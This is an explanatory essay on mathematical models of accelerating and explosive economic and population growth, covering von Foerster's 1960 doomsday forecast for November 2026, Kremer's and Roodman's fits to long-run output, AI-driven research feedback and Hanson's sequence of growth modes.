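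Economists who tried to explain growth from within the model often got a result that depended on a parameter having one exact value. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* cites Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, in which doubling the capital per worker exactly doubles each worker's productivity. If the factor were 2.1, output would go to infinity, and if it were 1.9, growth would fade to zero. Solow remarked that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect the factor to be exactly two.

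In Jones's research equation, if population grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1 − φ) for any φ below 1, so technology stays finite at every date. This requires no fine-tuning of the parameters, but population growth must not depend on output. Whether an economy blows up therefore depends at least as much on what determines population as on how hard research is.

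Decay can also prevent a blow-up when B is positive. If y loses a fixed percentage each year, it goes to infinity when s y^B starts above that percentage and shrinks towards zero when s y^B starts below it. Roodman simulated two economies that began with the same population and almost the same amounts of everything else, 0.03117 units in one and 0.03107 in the other. The poorer one declined. The other barely changed for a very long time and then exploded around 1800, a date Roodman had aimed for when he chose the starting value.

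### Accelerating for ever without a blow-up

In all these models growth rates depend on powers, and any B above zero is enough for a blow-up. Lee's model uses logarithms instead. In its simplest form, the growth rate is k times ln y, so ln y grows exponentially and y is a double exponential (the exponential of an exponential). If growth is 3% today and k is 1%, growth will reach 6% in about 70 years and 12% in about 140. The growth rate will eventually pass any given number, but y will be finite on every date.

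In Lee's version, going from one million people to two million speeds up progress as much as going from one billion to two billion. In Kremer's, the second doubling has a thousand times the effect of the first. Lee's doubling times keep shrinking, but roughly in the proportions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so their sum grows without limit.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a test for any equation of the form dy/dt = f(y). The variable y takes dy/f(y) years to rise by a small amount dy. If the sum of these times from today's level to infinity is finite, y blows up. This happens when f(y) is y^1.01 or y (ln y)², but not when it is y ln y, which is Lee's case. Among simple formulas, the gap between exponential growth and a blow-up is therefore narrow.

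Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide growth explosions in the same way. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They think Vinge had Type II in mind and Kurzweil Type I. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, list a permanent rise in the growth rate, like that of the Industrial Revolution, as a separate possibility. The sudden changes that Hanson calls singularities are therefore neither type.

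A simple example of a Type I explosion is an economy in which output equals technology (A) times capital, with no labour needed. If the economy invests a share s of its output and its capital never wears out, output grows at sA plus the growth rate of technology. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year and sA is 1% today, so output grows at 3%. After 35 years, technology has doubled and output grows at 4%. After 230 years, technology has improved a hundredfold and output grows at 102%. Output does not reach infinity in finite time because technology improves at a fixed rate, however large output becomes.

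The explosion becomes Type II if capital also produces the ideas. Aghion and colleagues suppose that dA/dt = K A^φ, where K is capital, while labour and ideas produce the goods that society invests. Technology then grows at the rate K A^φ/A, and capital grows at a rate proportional to A/K. Multiplying the two rates cancels K, so their product is proportional to A^φ. Because technology grows faster than capital, its growth rate must be at least the square root of this product. That rate therefore rises at least in proportion to A^(φ/2), so technology reaches infinity in finite time whenever φ is above zero.

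A blow-up doesn't require full automation, even with a fixed population. In another of their examples, capital has an exponent of 0.5 in both the production and research equations, and φ is also 0.5. Output then blows up if a 1% improvement in technology raises it by more than 0.5%. Jones later noted in the margin that the last step of their proof was wrong, and pointed readers to a correct proof by Philip Trammell.

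### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to put Vinge's singularity into equations, and he, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed whether the equations led to infinity. The idea is that computers do the research that makes computers faster. Ray Solomonoff had described a simple case in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the computers doing the research now run twice as fast. The third takes six months, and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

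Whether knowledge reaches infinity in finite time depends on how computer speed increases with knowledge. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, and suppose that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. If each new unit of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, V is an exponential function of W and there is a blow-up. As Ord recounts, Moravec found that a blow-up still occurs if V grows more slowly with W, in proportion to W². If V is only proportional to W, knowledge just grows exponentially.

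Kurzweil preferred the proportional version. He added that society spends exponentially more on computers over time, which turns exponential growth into double exponential growth but still doesn't produce a blow-up. According to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020), Moravec himself considered the assumptions behind a blow-up too optimistic. Everyone in this argument accepted that faster computers would speed up research. They disagreed about one exponent, and there were no data on machines doing their own research to settle it.

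Ord points out that feedback takes time, which is a difficulty for both sides. A new chip has to be designed and built before it can help design the next one. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the level stays finite. For example, the rule dy/dt = y² gives a blow-up, but if y increases by y² once a year, it grows only as a double exponential. With separate rounds, y can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their lengths to have a finite sum.

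Kremer's model also loses its blow-up if children need twenty years to become inventors. Growth still accelerates, but today's progress then depends on the population of twenty years ago, which was finite.

### When the equation must fail

Blow-up equations leave out something that would keep the result finite, and we can use the growth rate to estimate when the omission starts to matter. Before a blow-up at time T, the growth rate is 1/(B × years left until T). Suppose that human populations can't grow by more than 5% a year. With B = 1, the equation requires 5% growth twenty years before T, so it must fail by then.

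Kremer's full model shows how growth could stop following the single equation long before anything becomes infinite. The equation works only while population can keep up with technology. Once technology improves faster than people can multiply, income per person starts to rise. Kremer assumes that people have fewer children when they are rich enough, so population growth peaks and then declines.

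Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, describe singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The equation doesn't determine what kind of change will follow, so curves with the same B and T could lead to different outcomes. Roodman considers both a large but finite increase in output and a collapse, which could happen if growth destroys a resource it depends on.

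## What became of the forecast of infinite population in November 2026?

The most famous date predicted for a blow-up in a growth curve was Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, that world population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. On that day, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

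### Why growth might depend on numbers

Biologists usually assume that a population's growth rate falls as its numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food. The resulting S-shaped curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. Borrowing from game theory, they reasoned that creatures play against one another when they can't communicate, and what one gains another mostly loses, but that communication lets them form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may play better, so the growth rate may rise with numbers.

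They therefore made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is world population. This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale exponent B of 1/k, and its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" tested its growth formula against 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out estimates that seemed to be copied from others. It used the values of the formula's three constants that minimised the squared errors.

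| Constant | Fitted value | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | The year of the blow-up |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ | The size of the population at a given distance from the blow-up |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | How steeply population rises as the blow-up approaches |

Since k is almost 1, the population on the curve in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. The curve typically differed from the estimates by 7%.

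The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who called the exact day a joke and pointed out the margin of five and a half years either way, from 2021 to 2032. That margin applies only if population growth keeps following the equation.

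Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which they admitted was far longer than the age of the universe.

### Ahead of the curve, then far behind

The article drew immediate attention. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* treated it as a serious warning backed by "earnest and scholarly equations". Several readers wrote to *Science*, including the demographer Ansley Coale in 1961. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* describes his letter as part of a rich and sometimes petty debate. Von Foerster and his co-authors replied in 1962 with *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. In demography, a projection calculates what would happen under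 stated assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen.

Later articles on the question in *Science* included the mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and the cybernetics scholar Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, according to Umpleby's list, *Papers on World Population*. The table compares the equation with the United Nations' mid-year population estimates, in billions.

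| Year | 1960 equation | UN estimate | Actual population compared with the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% above |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 4% above |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 12% below |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | 38% below |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 72% below |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.30 | 98% below |

In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says population departed from the forecast in about 1993, halfway between the article's publication and its predicted doomsday. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. According to the UN's current estimates, population fell below the forecast between mid-1993 and mid-1994.

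Population growth fell behind the equation much earlier than population itself did. Between 1960 and 1975, population grew by 2.0% a year, faster than the 1.7% the equation required. Over the next fifteen years it grew by 1.8% a year, when the equation required 2.3%. Population stayed above the curve until the 1990s only because of its earlier lead. Umpleby was right in 1987 that population was ahead of schedule, but by then the equation required growth of 2.5% a year and the actual rate was well below that. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth had peaked in the 1960s, just as the forecast came out. By the end of 2025, the equation implied that world population was doubling every six months.

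### A straight line that bends

The physicist Victor Yakovenko returned to the forecast in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), which plots 1/N against time, where N is the population, using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. If population follows the hyperbola N = C/(T − t), 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up date T, so you can find T by extending the line. The 1960 article had plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left, which requires choosing a blow-up date before drawing the graph.

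From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. This is only about three years later than the 1960 fit, although it uses four more decades of data and different historical estimates. But Yakovenko found that the line can't be extended back before about 1700, because population then was growing much more slowly than this hyperbola requires. He needed two curves, both with the form

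growth rate = g₀ + N/C.

When population is small, g₀ dominates and growth is nearly exponential. When it is large, N/C dominates and growth is nearly hyperbolic.

| Period | g₀ per year | C, in billions of people × years | Blow-up if growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1700 | 0.036% | 1,090 | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | 0.17% | 263 | 2030 |

On the first curve, population grows almost exponentially until about 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years, and then its growth rate gradually rises. If population had stayed on this curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. The two curves cross in 1693, at 0.58 billion people. The growth rate there is about 0.09% a year on the first curve and 0.39% on the second, so the fit has a growth-rate break as well as a blow-up.

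The exact year makes the break look more certain than it is. Two curves fitted to different periods can cross in a single year even if the real change took a century. Yakovenko did not test whether a single smooth curve, or a break at another date, would fit as well. The result also depends heavily on estimates of ancient population. For 1693, the 1960 equation gives 0.57 billion people, almost the same as Yakovenko's curves. For AD 1, it gives about 95 million, while his slower curve gives about 190 million. One hyperbola can cover the whole period if the lower figure is right, but not if the higher one is.

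Yakovenko attributes the change to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. He shows that from 1700 to 2000, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. Before 1700, the two were unrelated. This correlation doesn't establish that fuel caused the faster population growth, since a population growing for some other reason would also burn more fuel.

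### Will population peak in 2030?

After 2000, the points on Yakovenko's graph rise above the straight line. To keep 1/N from reaching zero, he replaced the time left, T − t, with √((T − t)² + 32²), measured in years. A century before 2030, the added 32² changes the result by only about 5%. In 2030, T − t is zero, so the square root equals 32 and population reaches 263/32, or about 8.2 billion. His full fit gives a peak of 8.23 billion, after which population falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

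Yakovenko argues that population growth can't keep speeding up once its timescale is as short as a human life. In his formula, the growth time, which is 1 divided by the growth rate, never falls below 64 years. His argument is a sensible reason for hyperbolic growth to end, but it doesn't imply a peak in 2030. The peak comes at T, the date of the abandoned blow-up, because (T − t)² is smallest there. The fall mirrors the rise because (T − t)² is the same for equal times before and after T.

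The physicist Sergei Kapitza removed the infinity differently, by applying a similar correction to the number of people added each year. In his version, the yearly increase peaks at T, and population levels off under a ceiling without falling. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase had already peaked decades before 2030.

His choice of 2030 also depends partly on the correction. Using data up to 2000, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had tried blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko accepts that all three fit those data decently, with exponents between 0.88 and 1.14. He prefers 2030 because his square-root formula can't fit the years after 2000 with either of the later dates. *End of the world in 2026?* includes an interactive version of the 1960 model, in which a blow-up around 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

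World population has already passed the maximum Yakovenko predicted. In 2023, the last year in his data, it was 8.062 billion, about 170 million below that maximum, and it grows by about 70 million a year. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) cites UN data for a 2026 population of around 8.3 billion, which is 70 million above the maximum. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's, but the difference in 2023 was only about 30 million.

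A somewhat higher peak in 2030 is also unlikely. Births now outnumber deaths by about two to one, and the two would have to become equal within four years. The UN's 2024 projections have population peaking in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion, though the peak may come earlier. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis which found that women are probably already having too few children to replace their generation. Population can keep growing for decades after that point because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Yakovenko allows that the decline may come a decade or two after 2030, which he considers a tiny delay on the scale of human history. Such a delay would still mean that the formula had failed to predict the date of the peak.

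### Does the missed date discredit the model?

*Science* marked the anniversary with an article by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026), Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the 1960 paper with him, says Birchenall recognises the model's originality, successful predictions and eventual failure but misses the joke. In Rocha's account, von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026. He wanted to show that past data can't be used to predict a system that adapts, and to persuade people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

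The 1960 text supports the second of these aims much better than the first. Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They said it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, so they were not predicting that population would regulate itself. They also expected "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, based on the past hundred. That expectation is itself an extrapolation, which would be odd in a paper against extrapolation unless it was meant ironically.

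The forecast may have been a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers for his intentions, and notes that he had trained as a magician and never said in public that it was a joke. Von Foerster and his co-authors first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, then decided that it should be squeezed. He wrote a withering answer to a letter that *Science* was about to print, and had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a spoof. But he answered seriously when a woman in Nova Scotia wrote that growth would slow if women could choose how many children to have. He agreed and promised to use what influence he had.

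The paper's subtitle made the date conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. Population stopped growing that way, so the missed date can't show that earlier growth wasn't hyperbolic. Kremer's full model, for example, produces a hyperbola and then a slowdown. The missed date does count against the coalition argument as a general law. People in 2026 are more numerous and communicate far more easily than people in 1960, so by that argument population should be growing faster, but it is growing less than half as fast.

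Gibbs reports Cohen's criticism that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, in which more people always means faster growth. But the paper proposed cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family, to hold population steady. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, mostly without the kind of population control mechanism the paper proposed. Population is still growing because the death rate has also fallen by more than half.

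## Does one accelerating curve fit the history of world output?

World population stopped following a hyperbola in the second half of the twentieth century, but an accelerating curve might still describe world output, because people were also getting richer. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019 while population grew by only a quarter.

### A million years of population

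Kremer tested the idea on population, the usual stand-in for output in early history. He took 37 estimates from one million BC to 1980, calculated the average growth rate from each date to the next, and regressed growth on the population at the start of each period. If technology improved at a pace unrelated to the number of people, the slope would be zero. He found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, and that the line passed almost exactly through the origin. Random errors in the old figures should have obscured this pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes a population look both smaller and faster-growing than it was.

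He then let the data choose the exponent B.

| Last period starts in | Weighting | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Longer periods count for more | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1960 | Longer periods count for more | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 1980 | All periods count equally | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 1960 | All periods count equally | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Kremer preferred the weighted estimates, because average growth is less erratic over a thousand years than over ten. He warned that a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well. All four estimated exponents are far above zero, so each implies a blow-up.

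The straight-line regression explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, but it fits early history poorly. Between 5000 and 4000 BC, Kremer's data have population growing by 0.034% a year, while a slope of 0.52 points per billion implies about 0.003%. The error is only 0.03 percentage points, so it barely affects the regression's overall fit, but the actual rate was about thirteen times the predicted one. Errors like this compound over millennia. With that slope, the population of Europe, Asia and Africa would have grown by about 18% between 10,000 BC and 1500, whereas it actually grew more than 150-fold.

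The regression also can't establish that population caused the acceleration. Kremer found that an exponential function of the calendar year, given the right timescale, could replace population in the regression. He therefore looked for regions that had been isolated from one another to compare.

### Worlds cut off by the sea

At the end of the Ice Age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. Kremer assumed that each part began with similar technology and a population proportional to its area. If more people produce more inventions, the largest landmass should have been furthest ahead by 1500, when Europeans had just restored contact.

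| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 million | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians lacked even these, and had lost the skill of making bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island. If technology were unrelated to area, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

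This is better evidence for a link between population and invention than the regression, but it rests on five cases. Anything else that comes with a large landmass, such as more species worth domesticating, would produce the same ranking. Kremer's model also fits the population sizes less well than their ranking. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated population, even though he used one of the lower estimates. To match the Old World, he had to assume that population speeds up growth more than six times as strongly as in his own regression.

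### A date of 2052, plus or minus ten

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, predicted that population and the economy would both reach a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. When they fitted a blow-up curve directly, many different dates fitted about equally well. So they fixed three dates in advance for each series, from 2030 to 2050 for population and from 2040 to 2060 for world output, and found that the data lay near a straight line on a suitably stretched plot for every date. This is evidence of acceleration, but the researchers chose the dates themselves, and the test could not distinguish between them.

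When Johansen and Sornette let the blow-up date vary, the fit to population gave 2078, and the fits to two American share indices gave 2068 and 2067. World output gave no reliable date. They got their estimate of 2052, with a margin of ten years, by adding a wave to the population curve, with swings that come faster as the blow-up approaches. This raises the number of adjustable constants from four to seven, for a series with few points. The best fit gave 2056, and another solution gave 2079. The margin comes from refitting the wavy curve to slightly shortened or extended versions of the data, so it measures how much the answer depends on a few points. It doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of formula, and the second solution falls outside it.

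The economic half of the claim rests mainly on the Dow Jones share index, for which they got 2053 after discarding most of their fits because the constants fell outside the ranges they considered reasonable. In the formula they used for the Dow, the index reaches a finite value in 2053 with an infinitely steep slope, which is a different kind of singularity from an infinite population. The formula predicted a Dow of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and was still below 50,000 at the end of 2025.

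### Shocks that last

When growth speeds up as output rises, a shock to output changes everything that comes after it. Suppose output is growing at 3% a year and B is 1, so that the growth rate is proportional to output and the blow-up is 33 years away. If an invention suddenly doubles output, the growth rate doubles too, and the wait falls to 17 years. A plague that cuts output slows growth and delays the blow-up. This is a deeper problem with fitting a smooth curve, which treats every shock as an error that leaves the rest of the curve unchanged.

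Kremer partly avoided this by predicting each period's growth from the population recorded at its start. Within a period, however, his equation still leaves out the effect of early shocks on later growth. Roodman shows that this makes the method inconsistent. If the equation is right for five-year steps, a shock in the first five years changes the expected growth in the next five, so the same equation cannot also be right for ten-year steps. Kremer applies it to periods ranging from ten years to 700,000.

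Roodman's solution is a stochastic differential equation, which adds a random push at every instant:

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

Here Y is gross world product. The first term is the feedback from output to growth, and δ is a constant rate of decay or growth. The last term adds randomness, where dW is a step in a random walk whose variance grows in proportion to time, and σ sets the strength of the random changes. Because each random change alters Y, it also affects later growth.

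Roodman chose this form of randomness because it makes the equation solvable. The substitution X = Y^(−B), which also solves the version without shocks, turns the equation into a process that economists use to model interest rates. The solution gives the probability of every possible output at a later date, given output at an earlier one, whether the dates are nine years apart or five thousand. Roodman then searched for the constants that make the recorded history most probable.

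To compare the methods, Roodman simulated thousands of histories with a B of 0.552 and tried to recover it. Kremer's method overestimated B by only 0.02 on average, but its estimates varied nearly three times as much as those from Roodman's method. The inconsistency therefore reduces precision more than it biases the estimate. For population, Roodman gets a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03. Most of that gap must come from something else, such as the different periods covered or the way each method weighs small errors in ancient growth rates.

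### Four fits

Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person to get a series for world output, and fitted his equation to four versions of it. The blow-up year is the median, the year by which output reaches infinity in half of the possible futures starting from 2019. The last column gives the growth rate that each fit implies for an economy of 2019's size.

| Data start in | Data after 1950 | B | Median blow-up year | Standard error | Implied growth in 2019 |
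|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years | 8.5% |
| 10,000 BC | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years | 4.4% |
| 10,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years | 7.1% |

Roodman mildly prefers the last fit because it leaves out the time before language, when ideas could not spread as they do now. In the first fit, an economy as small as that of a million years ago has a 98% chance of never taking off, which would make civilisation a fluke. Using one figure per decade also keeps short booms and recessions out of the data. Growth tends to fall back after a boom, and if the equation doesn't account for the boom, the slowdown counts as evidence that a larger economy doesn't grow faster.

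These arguments are reasonable, but switching from yearly to ten-yearly data makes the blow-up 19 years earlier in one case and 26 years earlier in the other. Errors in the ancient figures have less effect on the date, provided they are all too high or all too low. When Roodman divided the earliest figures by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, the preferred date moved to 2050, and when he multiplied instead, it moved to 2043.

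In all four versions, he firmly rejected a single exponential with random shocks. He did not test his equation against a series of separate growth modes like Hanson's.

### Where the curve misses

On a plot with both axes suitably stretched, the preferred curve passes so close to the data that the rise of farming and industry appear as only small deviations. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tested this impression by refitting the equation at each date to earlier data only, then finding where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, although the fit by then included the start of the industrial revolution. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The four figures from 1990 onwards were all low relative to the simulated outcomes.

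The constants of the preferred fit give a growth rate for any level of output. The table compares that rate at the start of each period with the growth rate over the whole period in Roodman's data.

| Period | Growth implied by the fit | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
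| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

For almost three centuries, growth was faster than the curve predicts, but it has been slower since about 1980. Even using the full data, Roodman found that each observation from 1960 onwards ranked lower among the predicted outcomes than the one before.

Roodman's median date for the blow-up is only 28 years after 2019, although the formula 1/(B × growth rate) gives 60 years with a B of 0.55 and growth of about 3%. The gap arises because his equation starts from the level of output in 2019 but doesn't use the actual growth rate. At that level the fitted growth rate is 7.1%, which gives 25 years. Random shocks add roughly three more years, because equal percentage gains and losses leave output slightly lower. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10%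 gain is a 1% loss.

You could instead make the curve match both the level and the growth rate of output in 2019, which would put the blow-up around 2080. But with B still at 0.55, this would more than halve the fitted growth rate at every earlier date. The original fit already grows far more slowly than output did in the late nineteenth century, so no curve with this exponent matches both that period and the present.

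Roodman's equation can still pass some statistical tests because it allows for very large shocks. At 2019's level of output, the preferred fit implies random swings of around 10% in a typical year. In his data, world output fell in only one year after 1950, by less than 1%. With swings that large, forty years of slower-than-expected growth look like moderately bad luck. The equation also implies that the percentiles of successive observations should be unrelated, but they are related in all four fits.

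The same equation does worse on other series. Fitted to population alone, it gives a median blow-up in 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. For output per person, B is 1.7, and an economy starting in 10,000 BC typically blows up around 6800 BC. Output per person stayed nearly flat for millennia and then rose steeply. Fitting that pattern takes an exponent so high that a few lucky shocks can set off a blow-up in the Stone Age. Roodman suspects that a single variable can't reproduce both the long flat stretch and the take-off, because output per person stayed flat as population grew to absorb each gain in output.

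### A date that keeps receding

When Roodman ended the ten-yearly series in 2000, the median predicted blow-up was in 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, an essay on using the equation to forecast when AI will transform the economy, shows that the predicted date has been moving later for decades and compares this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away.

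The blow-up date moves later whenever growth is slower than the curve requires. In 2019, output had to grow about 6.6% in a year to bring the blow-up a full year closer, so a year of 3% growth brought it less than half a year closer.

The preferred fit's median path puts world output about 56% higher in 2025 than in 2019. Actual output was roughly 20% higher, after it shrank in the 2020 pandemic, rebounded in 2021 and then grew by a little over 3% a year. If the same equation starts from the actual 2025 level, the median blow-up comes at about 2050. Refitting the equation would probably make the date even later, since the new data would also lower the estimated strength of the feedback.

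### A broken link, or a pause?

The equation leaves out the demographic transition, when birth rates fell as incomes rose and the link from more output to more people ended. A curve fitted to twelve thousand years of history mostly reflects growth before that change. It may be a fair guide to how growth would behave if something restored the link, as AI workers might, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

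Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns in growth were followed by bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He also thinks economists lack a good explanation for steady growth. Jones attributes it to population growth, but Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. This objection is weaker than it looks, because growth in Jones's theory depends on the number of researchers, which grew much faster than the population.

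Another possible defence of the curve is that official statistics miss much of the value of new products, so actual growth is closer to the curve than it seems. The economist Brad De Long allowed for this by adding a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000. That adds only 0.7 percentage points a year, while the gap between the curve and the data is now more than three points. Roodman left the adjustment out because products also improved before 1800, so correcting the whole series would raise early growth too.

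Besides the time innovations take to spread, Roodman says the equation ignores two things that would matter more as growth sped up. People would change how much they invest and consume, and the economy would run into limits on energy and natural resources.

To explore the second of these, Roodman added natural resources to his simulated economy of technology, capital, people and skills. The stock of resources slowly renews itself but shrinks as output grows. The renewal brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Then the economy used up its resources, and output crashed to almost nothing. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people would presumably react before the collapse. But output in the simulation accelerates for millennia without reaching infinity, so he argues that the infinities in simpler models are no reason to reject accelerating growth as an account of the past.

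## Were farming and industry separate growth modes?

Roodman's curve rises too slowly for the nineteenth century and too fast for the decades since 1980. That could happen if growth sped up in steps instead of following one curve. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, each growing exponentially at its own rate. Total growth speeds up only when a faster mode outgrows a slower one.

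### How a small sector changes the pace

Suppose 99% of an economy grows at 1% a year and the other 1% grows at 5%. The ratio of the fast part to the slow part starts at 1/99 and rises by 4% a year, so the two parts are equal after ln(99)/0.04 years, or about 115.

| Year | Fast sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.04% |
| 50 | 7% | 1.28% |
| 100 | 36% | 2.42% |
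| 115 | 50% | 3.00% |
| 150 | 80% | 4.21% |
| 200 | 97% | 4.87% |

In the first fifty years, the growth rate rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice among ordinary booms and slumps. Over the next hundred years, it more than triples. It never passes 5%, so this kind of acceleration doesn't lead to a blow-up.

Many sectors have grown faster than the economy around them without speeding up its total growth. Hanson argues that they almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast sector changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match. Farming is a good candidate for such a sector, because farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before the transition.

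### Four exponentials or three

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, measured by the number of people it could support at subsistence. Most come from De Long's series. For the period before 10,000 BC, he had only two figures, based on genetic evidence: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. His growth rate for hunters comes almost entirely from these two figures, which imply 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or about one every 220,000 years.

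His first model is a sum of exponentials. With four of them, the average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These are presumably errors in the logarithm, because he fitted logarithms and no smooth curve could stay within 2% of the medieval population as it rose and fell.

One of the four terms doubles every 58 years and doesn't correspond to any obvious stage of history. Hanson thought it was only there to slow down the transition from farming to industry. He therefore tried a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which has an extra parameter, a, for each transition:

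output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Here x is the old mode and y is the new one. The growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is y^a/(x^a + y^a). If a is 1, output is the sum of the two modes and the weight is the new mode's share of output. If a is very large, output nearly equals the larger mode, so the growth rate changes almost at once. If a is close to zero, the weights change very slowly and the transition takes a long time.

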